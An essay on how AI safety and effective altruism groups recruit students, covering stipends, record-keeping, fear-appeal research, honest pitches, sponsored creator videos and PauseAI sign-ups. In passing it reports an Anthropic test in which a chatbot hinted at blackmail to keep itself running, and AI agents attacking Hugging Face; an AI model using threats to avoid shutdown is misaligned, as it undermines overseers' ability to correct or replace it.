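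The foundation stopped taking new applications for undergraduate stipends at the end of 2024, mostly for the sake of appearances. It reasoned that students who already have to explain unusual ideas should not also have to defend their pay. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that a funder that believed in cost-effectiveness was giving up a cost-effective grant because outsiders found it weird, and he saw a hint of deception in that. Another commenter wanted an exception for students in financial need, since unpaid organizing favours those with family money. The reluctance to mention stipends seems more worrying than the stipends themselves, because a student who knows that an organizer earns $25 an hour can allow for it when weighing what the organizer says.

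Undergraduates who run AI safety clubs now get their expenses covered through Kairos but no stipend. Open Philanthropy handed most of this funding to Kairos in 2025. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* offered each group $500 initially and more once its organizers had drafted a budget. Groups would receive the money on a card with a spending limit instead of through a payment to someone's bank account. Graduate students can still apply for a stipend, and the same rule appears in Ogar's July listing, *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (2026). For effective altruism groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* invites applicants to get in touch if "the lack of an organizer stipend" is a problem.

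The larger sums go to professional staff. Kairos, which has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, advertises generalist posts at $105,000 to $145,000 and senior ones at up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* says the most impactful careers to come out of these clubs have often been the organizers' own, so ambitious students have a reason to want their club to do well even if they are unpaid.

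### Keeping records on students

A club has to know who signed up and who asked to hear about jobs. A student who fills in a form for this knows she is leaving a record, but she doesn't expect a friendly talk about her doubts to become an entry that other organizers can read. Hawking's rule of thumb was to avoid anything that many people would find creepy if they knew about it, and to check with friends outside the movement, because organizers may have lost their sense of what is creepy. This is nearly the same test as asking whether organizers could disclose a method and still use it.

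Record-keeping is about to become more centralized. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database in which organizations share information about programme participants and job applicants. Kairos calls it "consent-first" and says that people will be able to see everything in their profiles, add to it, or opt out at any time. That is much better than keeping notes on students without their knowledge. But Kairos also wants Talent Commons to become the standard place to look for recruits. If it does, a student who opts out will be harder for employers to find, which will put pressure on her to take part. Later programmes could also see a club organizer's early judgement of her, so organizers should ask before they write anything down and show her what they wrote.

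In its application for club leaders, *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026), Kairos asks applicants who give a university email address for another one they are likely to keep after graduating. That makes sense for an organization trying to follow people into their careers, and applicants can see why it asks.

### Whom to recruit and what to offer

*Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, based largely on ideas from a January 2025 workshop, sets out a strategy for short AI timelines. Its reasoning is that once AI can do nearly all remote work, it will also do the safety research, so a recruit matters only if she can contribute before then. Clubs should therefore focus on people who could do useful work within two or three years, by recruiting graduate students and professors with relevant skills, running selective courses, and holding small gatherings instead of large events.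 Students who can't do technical research in time should consider governance. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters cited, had given a 50% chance that this level of automation would arrive by the end of 2027.

A commenter doubted that graduate students were better recruits, arguing that people with little experience had produced some of the best safety work and that an undergraduate might well achieve more over two years. Kairos has moved in the same direction and is expanding its support for university groups, partly because of the five-to-nine-month estimate. But that estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top 30% in its club programme, so an organizer should not quote it to a typical first-year student.

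One reason to recruit graduate students and professors, whatever the AI timelines, is that they are harder to impress. A doctoral student in machine learning can often tell when an organizer is repeating something he hasn't checked, and she already has a career to go back to. Mukobi instead planned to avoid professors who did not already agree.

A club can also recruit by offering skills instead of a belief. An organizer who had handled marketing for Columbia's effective altruism group found that a poster inviting students to talk about AI attracted applicants, but not talented machine learning students. He recommended imitating ML @ Berkeley, a club of about 50 students who worked 15 unpaid hours a week on projects and courses. The club accepted only about 7% of applicants, and some of its projects became published papers. Students in such a club learn something useful whether or not AI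 turns out to be dangerous, and the club doesn't have to frighten them into joining.

An Oxford organizer objected that a career club may train people who mainly want to make AI more powerful. Oxford's group ran its research projects after the introductory course for that reason. The Columbia organizer suggested a technical training course instead, during which the club could gauge how much each student cared about catastrophe. He added that students might come to care mostly through the club's social life, with AI risk a frequent topic and safety researchers at dinner. This would bring back the original problem in a less visible form. A student who came for the machine learning and slowly absorbed her friends' fears might never hear anyone make the case for them, so she would have no chance to dispute it. A career club has to say at the start what it hopes its members will come to care about.

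An organizer familiar with Kairos says its programmes screen hard for people who care about making AI go well. Alice may fail that test, which Bob passes easily. McCurdy's team used a better test to decide which groups to support. It interviewed would-be organizers and gave them counterarguments, and its most common reason for declining a group was that the organizers agreed with the ideas without really understanding them. A selective club could interview its applicants the same way.

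Broad entry lets in more people who disagree, but most of them will never work in the field. An early critic of AI safety clubs argued for replacing them with targeted recruitment. The critic noted that technical hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had attracted about 100 applicants for each place. Many of those applicants were underqualified, so the ratio overstates the odds against a well-prepared student. Still, a club that invites everyone should be worth attending for those who won't get such a job.

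In summer 2026 Scott Alexander used his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to announce a broad recruitment drive for effective altruism groups at universities. He wrote that little time was left before human-level AI, and that the movement had plenty of money from people whom AI had recently made rich but too few people to use it well. At colleges without a group, anyone who could fill in a form and bring a sign could host a meetup, as could AI safety clubs.

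The instructions to hosts were much gentler than the reason for the drive. Alexander asked for a fun, low-commitment event with a recruitment pitch of five minutes at most. He warned against making everyone sit through slides, told clubs with a set syllabus to hold a separate social event, and suggested taking contact details from people who wanted to hear about future meetings. Matt Reardon, a founder of the Network for EA Support & Training, which sponsored the drive, similarly says that groups should be places where people form their own views about which problems matter most. The five-minute limit is easy for hosts to keep and for students to check, but it covers only the first meeting, and hosts can get money and advice to turn that meeting into a permanent group.

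## Writing the first message: what fear does to an audience

An organizer writing to a mailing list has about a paragraph to make the pitch, compared with the five minutes that Scott Alexander's hosts have. If the organizer writes that AI could kill everyone, the message is a fear appeal, which means it describes a threat in order to change what its audience does. Psychologists have tested fear appeals for decades, mostly on topics such as smoking, safe sex and vaccination. An organizer can learn something from their experiments about who will come to the meeting, but much less about who will change careers.

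### From threat to action or defence

The best-known theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to the model, a computer science student who reads that AI may cause human extinction first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to reach her (susceptibility). Extinction is as severe as a threat can get, but she may think it won't happen, or not in her lifetime. In that case she isn't frightened and has no reason to read on.

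If the threat seems both serious and likely to a student, she becomes frightened and then considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could do it (self-efficacy). Asking her by email to take up AI safety research therefore raises doubts about whether the research would prevent anything and whether she would be any good at it.

Her response depends on how the two appraisals compare. If she thinks something would work and that she could do it, she acts on the danger, perhaps by going to the meeting. If the threat seems too big for her to do anything about, she deals with her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, decide that the organizers are cranks, or resist because she feels pressured, which psychologists call reactance. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, calls these two outcomes danger control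 and fear control. According to the model, making an email more frightening will backfire if it leaves readers feeling helpless.

An organizer who learns this theory could easily misuse it by assuming that everyone who calls the club alarmist is in fear control. A student defending herself against a frightening idea may say exactly the same thing as one who has found a flaw in the argument. Health researchers can often tell the two apart because they know that tetanus is dangerous and that the vaccine works. Organizers don't have equivalent knowledge about the danger of AI or the effectiveness of safety work, so they should answer the objection.

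### What the experiments found

Researchers usually report the effect of a message as *d*, the difference between the people who saw it and a comparison group, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) pooled earlier studies and found that strong fear appeals persuaded better than weak ones. Strong fear combined with strong efficacy messages changed behaviour most, and strong fear with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensiveness. Telling people that the action works had an effect of 0.26 on behaviour (12 studies), and telling them that they can do it had an effect of 0.25 (11 studies).

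Peters, Ruiter and Kok were stricter in *Threatening communication* (2013). They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, not what they thought or intended. Only six studies qualified, which is a small sample. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (effect size 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (0.71). The second result suggests that fear can be useful, since telling people they can solve a problem does little if they aren't worried about it.

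The largest of these analyses, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), is more favourable to fear. It combined 248 samples with 27,372 people and found an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, which puts the average person who saw the frightening message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Messages with an efficacy statement did better (0.43) than messages without one (0.21), and the analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. But in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (-0.05), so an organizer who has already used the word "extinction" probably gains little by describing it.

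The two analyses seem to disagree about what happens without efficacy because they tested different things. A message can leave out efficacy without making people feel helpless. Most smokers, for example, already know what quitting involves, so they can fill in what a warning omits. A student has no experience of preventing an AI catastrophe, so if an email leaves out what she could do, Peters, Ruiter and Kok's result for low efficacy may describe her better than Tannenbaum and colleagues' average.

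The argument sharpened in 2018, when Kok and colleagues concluded in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that the evidence did not support positive effects of fear appeals, and complained that health psychologists were promoting them anyway. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Much of this dispute is between two groups of researchers. Peters, Ruiter and Kok wrote the 2013 analysis and co-wrote the 2018 critique, while Dolores Albarracín co-wrote both the 2015 analysis and the reply. By the end of the exchange, the two groups agreed on the point that matters most to a recruiter: frightening people who feel unable to act has a small effect at best, unless something also raises their sense of efficacy. They still disagreed about whether such messages merely fail or do harm.

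Researchers also disagree about which kind of efficacy matters. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a sceptical review, puts self-efficacy first. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, coded self-efficacy and response efficacy separately across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action was effective. Telling people they could take the action made no difference, and neither did telling them it was ineffective.

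AI safety recruiters can't honestly assure students that the recommended action will work, though that assurance seems to help a fear message most. A nurse can say that a vaccine prevents tetanus, but nobody can say that one more safety researcher, or a thousand more, will prevent extinction. Organizers who read these studies for tips will be tempted to promise it anyway. The last of Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggests that admitting doubt about the remedy may weaken a message less than organizers fear. But the messages behind that result concerned matters such as breast self-examination, where people lose little by acting even if the action doesn't work.

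### From vaccinations to careers

In 145 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, the participants were university students, like the people clubs recruit. The effect on these students was 0.34. Most of the messages (202 samples) were about health, but the effect was not detectably different for other topics.

The actions studied are much less similar to those asked of students. Fear appeals worked about twice as well for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated (an effect size of 0.43), as for things they have to keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). Going to an introductory talk is a one-off action, but a career means thousands of working days. Roughly four in five of the samples measured the result on the same day as the message, so they show little about a decision students make over several years.

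Even for vaccination, there is less evidence that fear appeals change people's behavior than that they change attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

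A smoker who quits protects her own lungs, but a student who goes into AI safety does almost nothing to protect herself in particular, because the danger depends on what companies and governments do. Climate change is a closer comparison in this respect. In *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole found that frightening pictures of climate change caught people's attention but were generally poor at getting them personally engaged. The images that made the problem seem most important could also make people feel least able to do anything about it. Later work by O'Neill and others in Australia, Britain and the United States also found that pictures of climate impacts made the problem seem more important but made people feel less able to act on it.

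*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a 2024 experiment by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, is the most useful climate study for recruiters. It tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased people's willingness to share climate information online more than any other intervention. But no intervention increased the one action that took effort, a dull task that earned donations for tree planting, and several reduced it. Sharing a post is more like signing up for a talk, while the dull task is more like the work that follows, though neither is close to choosing a career.

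### Tests of AI warnings

Experiments on AI warnings have so far measured people's beliefs, not their actions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people across three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, present harms worried them more. This is evidence against Timnit Gebru's claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms, at least among members of the public reading headlines. The experiments didn't test the effect on students of spending eight weeks on extinction and none on present harms, such as those from mortgage algorithms.

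Experts are harder to persuade. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 of them, who each rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one short text. The texts were a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, for comparison, a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. One respondent dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending trend lines.

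Only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued to the last part of the survey after the readings, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Its result still fits the Harvard event, where newcomers raised their risk estimates and none of the self-described experts did. The ranking of the texts gives organizers a weak reason to prefer a sober argument to a dramatic scenario, particularly when writing to graduate students in machine learning.

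Some students may react to the warning by avoiding AI altogether. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, made this objection in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. He had asked people who worried about extinction how it would happen and found their answers vague. He reported that high school students taking courses designed by Kira Learning had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction and didn't want to be part of that.

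Ng doesn't say how many students said this, who asked them or whether any changed their plans. He has a stake in students' enthusiasm for AI because his investment fund's portfolio includes Kira Learning, just as he says some people who spread the fear have a stake in it. The reaction he describes is still plausible, and it need not be defensive, because a student who believes that AI might kill everyone has a decent reason not to help build it. But AI safety clubs need people who understand AI, so if Ng is right, they may be putting off some of the students they most want. The fear-appeal studies don't show whether this happens, because they measure whether people did what the message recommended, not what else they gave up.

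### Leading with personal danger

The argument for a blunt first message came partly from a wish to skip the philosophy. Effective altruism groups used to introduce existential risk through longtermism, the view that the huge number of people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in decisions now. In a 2022 post, *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, the AI researcher Neel Nanda argued that this was an unnecessary distraction. He wrote that anyone who accepts at least a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in their lifetime already has enough reason, under most moral views, to act.

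Nanda is right that the philosophy is optional. Brian Berkey, a Wharton ethicist and long-standing effective altruist, doesn't accept the ethical framework behind longtermism but still thinks existential risks deserve the greater attention they now get, according to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*. A student can also judge the claim that she might die without deciding what she owes to future people. Berkey nevertheless dislikes effective altruism's shift towards AI, which he fears will attract only "a narrow circle of people" and put off those who care about global poverty. His objection is strong for an effective altruism group but weaker for an AI safety club, which doesn't claim to be about poverty.

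A shorter pitch also has to rest on fewer claims, and it may be that nobody checks them. The same magazine describes how Hazem Hassan, who revived the effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, began to consider a career in AI safety. He was moved by a forecast from a group of sceptical superforecasters, who gave a 7.6% chance of catastrophe by 2100, meaning that either AI would kill more than half of humanity or the average score in the World Happiness Report would fall below four out of ten. Hassan compared this to a game in which two people each pick a number from one to 13, and half of humanity dies if the numbers match. His comparison leaves out the possible fall in happiness scores.

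Hassan then asked whether it would be worth changing career to move the odds from one in 13 to one in 13.1, and he thought the answer was obviously yes. If one career could do that, he would be right. The change is only about 0.06 percentage points, but 131 people who each managed it would remove the risk completely. Kairos alone says that about 80 people from its programmes have taken jobs in the field, so the typical recruit can't have anything like that effect. The pitch draws attention to the size of the threat and presents an enormous assumption about response efficacy as if it were modest.

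The experiments offer only slight support for making the danger personal. Among Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples, messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility had an effect of 0.39, against 0.23 for severity alone, though the difference could be due to chance. In a 1965 study, a threat to the listener's family moved attitudes in the intended direction (0.84), a threat to his country had almost no effect (0.01), and a threat to the listener himself moved attitudes in the opposite direction (-0.52). Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, too few to justify writing to students about threats to their families.

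### Three real pitches

The first of these pitches is Gabriel Mukobi's September 2022 email to Stanford students, which offered boba tea. The second is an email he sent after a March 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development. The email warned that rapid progress was leaving safety behind and that "everyone" was starting to notice the consequences, with each word linked to a recent article, tweet or video. The Anchorage Daily News quotes both emails. The third pitch is the Virginia AI Security Initiative's home page as of August 2026.

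| Part of the model | Stanford, September 2022 | Stanford, spring 2023 | Virginia, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Harm from AI that doesn't share human values | "Existential risks" |
| Susceptibility | No odds or date in the quoted passages | Consequences already visible; safety falling behind | Advanced AI could come "sooner than expected" |
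| Response efficacy | Giving AI human values could lead to an "amazing world" | "Nobody even knows how to do this yet" | The field needs more researchers, policymakers and "bridge-builders" |
| Self-efficacy | A 30-minute introduction, tea and course credit | Little in the quoted passages | Courses, mentors and "clear pathways" into careers |

The second Stanford email is the most candid about the remedy, in saying that "nobody knows how." A fear-control theorist might call that a mistake, but it could be the most attractive part of the email to a student who likes open problems. The links are less candid, because they show that many people were talking about AI, not that the danger was growing. According to the newspaper, Mukobi was more measured in conversation than in his emails. It also reports that he found the theory hard to believe when he first heard it, which he could have said in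 an email.

Virginia's page is milder and gives the student more to do. Its weak point is the phrase "sooner than expected", which links to *AI 2027*, a scenario from forecasters who expect unusually fast progress. A student who doesn't follow the link won't learn that this is one forecast among many. "Clear pathways" also describes the route into a career without mentioning how many people complete it. None of the three pitches, as quoted here, gives the odds of catastrophe or of getting a job.

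A message can invite doubt in a few words. In 2023, the home page of the Global Challenges Project included the line "You're right to be skeptical of these claims".

### One email rewritten

Mukobi's first email is the easiest to fix because its main faults are omissions. The version below keeps the warning and the tea. Its course and job record come from the imaginary club with 50 participants and two jobs, and its odds come from the 2026 surveys.

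> Some people who study AI think it could lead to human extinction, or to people permanently losing control of their future. We run this club because we think they may be right. In the latest big survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of such an outcome was 10%, but only about a tenth of those asked replied. A separate panel of AI experts gave a 5% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Some good researchers think both numbers are far too high, and we'll discuss their reasons too. Nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI reliably safe. Research and policy might help, but we can't promise that they will, or that your own work would make a difference. If you'd like to hear more, you're welcome at a 30-minute introduction on Thursday at six, with boba tea. Afterwards you can apply for our eight-week course, which is unpaid and takes four hours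 a week. Of the 50 people who took it last year, two now have paid jobs in AI safety. If you're not interested, you don't need to reply, and we won't write to you again about this. If you're just busy, the course runs again in January.

The first sentence still names extinction as the threat, but readers can now see how likely various people think it is and how shaky the numbers are. The third paragraph leaves out the promise that the fear-appeal studies recommend, because the club can't keep it. The only action the email makes sound easy is attending a talk, which is easy. An organizer who finds the email too long could cut the second survey and leave the course description for the meeting, but should keep the figure of two jobs out of 50 if the email mentions careers.

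The honest version may bring in fewer students than the original, or it may bring in more of those who distrust a hard sell. No published experiment has compared the two. A club could send each version to a random half of its mailing list and count how many students sign up and how many finish the course. If 3% normally sign up, the club would need about 2,500 recipients for each version to detect a rise to 4.5%. Few clubs write to that many people, but Kairos supports enough clubs to run the test across several campuses.

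## Recruiting through videos and online creators

A club can email a few thousand students at most, but one video can reach more than a million people. Whoever pays for the video knows much less about its audience than a campus organizer knows about the students at a talk. The viewers include working adults and 13-year-olds watching alone. A student at a talk can ask the speaker about something that sounds wrong, but a viewer can only post a comment, which another viewer may answer.

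Age checks will not solve this soon, so creators should still assume that some of their viewers are children. Australia banned under-16s from social media in December 2025, and Freedom House found early signs that teenagers were evading the ban "at significant rates", according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance reshapes the internet as platform accountability gains ground*. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that California has passed a law that requires age checks and bars algorithmic feeds for under-16s.

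Platforms also recommend what people click on and keep watching, which often favours alarm. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species on YouTube, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot hinted at blackmail to keep itself running. The video flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the event where Spartz told other creators this story. Many people see a title without watching the video, and they would not have learned that this one was about an experiment.

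YouTube is adding a tool that compares several versions of a video and predicts which will hold viewers longest, according to Digiday's *The creator economy’s stance on AI is shifting — again*. A creator who relies on its predictions could publish the most frightening version without meaning to frighten anyone. But calmer videos can also do well. *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, Transformer's report on a bootcamp for creators, describes a TikTok that debunked false claims about data centres' water use and got more than 6 million views.

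### From a video to a sign-up

Viewers who want to act usually follow a link to a form, which may sign them up for a course, a petition or a volunteer group. Some also change their career plans. The founder of the Frame Fellowship, which trains creators, came across the *AI 2027* scenario a few months after graduating from UCLA, then turned down a six-figure consulting job and moved to the Bay Area to work on AI safety. The founder's account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, says that many people first learn about the subject from Rob Miles's videos or AI in Context. AI in Context is run by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, so the organization that makes the videos can also help viewers change career.

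Signing a petition requires much less. Creators in the Team Human campaign send their followers to its petition page, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which has a short statement calling for a global slowdown of AI. The form collects a name, email address, country and postal code, but not an age. The campaign uses the postal code to send the signature to the signer's representative. After signing, people can follow a link to other actions they could take.

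### Who pays and how many people watch

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has paid creators with large audiences because its own is tiny. The videos on its YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total by the time of the Washington Post article. One paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, had funded 30 media projects in about a year. It plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

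The Frame Fellowship trains creators instead of buying single videos. Its first round ran in San Francisco from January to March 2026, with 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants. Over the eight weeks, 60% of their output had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as extinction. They made more than 260 pieces, which the founder estimates got over 7 million views, or about 27,000 each. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows received funding or contracts from organizations including ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and BlueDot Impact. Even if nobody asks them to, fellows who hope for such a contract have a reason to share their funders' concerns or sound as if they do.

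Plz Don't Kill Us, the bootcamp where the water video was made, had much looser rules on content. Videos could be about anything, as long as they were not "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. Nearly 60 creators lived rent-free at a Berkeley conference centre throughout July 2026, and anyone who failed to post a video of at least 15 seconds each day had to leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the bootcamp's cost. One of the organizers, who uses the name keltan, hoped the bootcamp would get more views per dollar than advertising and also wanted friendly creators to call on later.

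Ronny Fernandez, another organizer, told Transformer that it was "really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp". He said he would encourage fellows to argue against taking existential risk seriously if that felt right to them. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one that did. Fernandez suggested one possible reason, that people tend to agree with organizers they think are cool. Another possible reason is that people who find the idea of existential risk silly are unlikely to apply to a bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us.

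Team Human, a far larger effort, launched on October 3, 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that has promised to deliver the signatures to legislators. Its website says that creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers have signed. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that these are not 300 million separate people, since someone may follow several of the channels, and that subscribers have not endorsed anything. Mark Rober's science channel, with 83 million subscribers, accounts for more than a quarter of the total. The list also includes channels popular with children, such as the Fun Squad.

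All these numbers measure audience size. They don't show how many viewers changed their minds, finished a course or found work in AI safety, so an organizer can't use them to compare a video with a campus fellowship.

### What PauseAI's sign-ups show

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI and has groups in 17 countries, has figures that come closer to testing whether alarm recruits people. Its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, according to a Guardian report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. PauseAI got 681 sign-ups in the week in September when Jacob Coxon warned that AI might kill everyone.

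The warning coincided with nearly seven times as many sign-ups as the attack, even though the attack was something AI systems had actually done and the warning was one researcher's opinion about the future. That doesn't prove that predictions of death recruit better than real incidents. Coxon's post had more than 170 million views, and many of its readers had probably already heard about Hugging Face. PauseAI also organized protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which gave frightened people something to join. The research on fear appeals suggests this could have mattered a good deal.

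Coxon's alarming post also drew very few volunteers for the number of people who saw it. Even if all 681 had come from it, which is unlikely, that would be about one for every 250,000 views.

Signing up takes a minute, and the weekly totals don't measure how many people ever went to a meeting. Turnout at London marches is a rough guide to participation, but it can't show how many new volunteers dropped out, because the sign-ups came from many countries and another group, Pull The Plug, helped organize the February 2026 march. About 300 people joined that march, up from a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, so the growth began well before the attack or the warning. A later march drew "hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. It would have drawn about 4,000 if attendance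 had risen as steeply as weekly sign-ups, which went from roughly 50 to 681.

Some volunteers stay involved. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that several people who attended one of its weekend events later met their members of the European Parliament. Joseph Miller suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run the British branch. PauseAI may reasonably consider his decision a success, but a sign-up count doesn't measure what a student gives up by making it.

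Organizers also can't tell from sign-ups what people are worried about. Campaigners told the Guardian that university students join because they fear AI will ruin their career prospects, although Miller hears about AI "killing everyone" more from young people than from others he talks to. Of the creators who signed Team Human's statement, Lindsay Nikole gave the environment as her main reason and Jenny Hoyos gave misinformation. Organizers may lose many people whose main worry isn't extinction if they send them a reading list about it.

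New volunteers also need the organization to last. A reader commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal, asked what PauseAI was telling its volunteers about having money only until October. People ought to know how long the money will last before they give up their evenings to run a local group.

### What critics say

Much of the criticism concerns money. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the Berkeley end of the movement a grift "fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm had just finished an eight-week bootcamp for creators, which weakens any objection he might have to training them. When Transformer asked the fellows at Plz Don't Kill Us whether they were manufacturing a movement that only looked spontaneous, one conceded that this fitted the technical definition. Another, Wyn, replied that artists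 have always needed resources and still succeed only if people connect with their work. That may be true, but viewers need to know who is paying for a video about the end of the world to decide how far to trust it.

The critics have a stronger case against Pull The Plug. Its *About Us* page describes a grassroots movement set up by "ordinary people", and two of its staff work on a universities campaign. Its organizers told the Guardian that it has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. The backer may have excellent motives, but a student thinking of joining cannot check them.

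Someone who sees only Hank Green's sponsored episode may assume that he shares ControlAI's fears, and a label saying who paid would not correct that impression. Green told the Washington Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He added that he takes a range of opinions seriously, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is a fair defence of his work as a whole, but it doesn't help viewers who see only the one episode.

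Other critics worry about simplification. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicts that a popular movement would fall for "reductive overtones" and confuse the policy debate. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks that experts underestimate how much complexity the public can handle. She may well be right, but a 15-second video is too short to include both a risk estimate and the reasons to doubt it.

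Longer formats can also blur the difference between positions. Team Human's page cites a call for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It also cites a statement in which AI company employees ask for help creating the means to slow development. As Diario TI notes, a person can support the employees' request without wanting the ban. Team Human links to both statements, but a hurried viewer is likely to think the employees support the ban too.

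A video can also alarm people without giving them anything to do. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports that many commenters were alarmed by a clip of a humanoid robot firing a toy gun at a person during a role play, and some expressed hopelessness. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI doom campaigns, warns that even messages that never call for violence can radicalize "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose." In the same article, the extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano says people can easily but wrongly confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology.

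Campaigners reply that joining a campaign helps people cope. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined Pull The Plug after a summer of growing alarm, told the Guardian she wanted others to see that they "don't have to feel powerless". That is a good reason to offer viewers something useful to do, but it doesn't justify frightening them further to get them to do it.

### Disclosure rules

The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides require creators to disclose a payment or other connection that viewers would not expect and that could affect how much they trust an endorsement. The commission wants the disclosure in the video, since many people never open the description. But the guides were written for people selling things, and the commission has limited power over nonprofits. YouTube's own rules are simpler to apply. Creators must tick a box when a video includes paid promotion, and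 YouTube then shows viewers a notice.

Videos that ask for a change in the law may also fall under rules on political advertising. In the European Union, paid messages designed to influence legislation can count as political advertising, which must be labeled and name its sponsor. California's Senate passed a bill on August 24, 2026 that would fine creators up to $5,000 for each undisclosed paid political post, according to Natural News' *California Senate Passes Bill to Penalize Influencers for Undisclosed Paid Political Posts* (2026). Natural News has a poor record for accuracy, so creators should check the bill's text and whether it has become law.

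Campaigns can also set stricter rules for themselves. Team Human says it did not pay creators to sign its statement. The Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, which the campaign says must be labelled. The distinction between unpaid signatures and sponsored videos is useful, but viewers may need help seeing it when the same creator does both.

### Commissioning a video

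If a student club pays a creator a few hundred dollars for a video, the creator should disclose the payment near the start, in their own voice, and make clear whose opinion the viewer is hearing. The creator could say, "The AI safety club at my university paid me to make this. I chose what to say, and I'm less worried than they are." If the club approved the script, the creator should say that instead. If the club's money comes from a larger funder, the club should name the funder in the video's description.

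The contract should require a source for every factual claim and let the creator include evidence against the club's position. It should also cover the title and thumbnail, because Spartz's experience suggests they can matter more than anything in the script. A simple check is to show them to someone who hasn't seen the video, ask what she thinks happened, and change them if she is wrong. Creators may need training as well as rules. *Trusted Creator Fellowship*, a University of Miami listing, describes a remote fellowship run by News Creator Corps that teaches fact-checking, sourcing and interviewing, though it isn't about AI.

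A student channel with 3,000 local viewers would probably suit this club better than a famous one with 3 million, since hardly any of the famous channel's viewers could come to a meeting. Before agreeing a fee, the club should ask the channel for figures on its viewers' ages, though children often lie about their age. The club should not recruit for careers through a channel made for children.

The video should end with something viewers can do that week. For students at the university, that could be an introductory talk, with the date and room given. Everyone else could get a page that sets out the evidence and the main objections, without having to give an email address. The club can then judge the video by how many people click, come to the talk, return for another meeting and finish the course, which would be more informative than its view count.

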